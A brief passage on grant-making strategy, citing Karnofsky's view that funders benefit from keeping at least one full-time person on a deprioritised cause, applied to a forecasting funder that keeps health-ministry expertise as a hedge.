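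Even a funder that moves most of its money to one side should consider keeping at least one person working on the other. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on each cause, plus one to three colleagues who know enough to give informed feedback. He thought returns diminished quickly after that. For a forecasting funder, keeping one person who knows the health ministries would make it much easier to move money back if the fast curve proves wrong.
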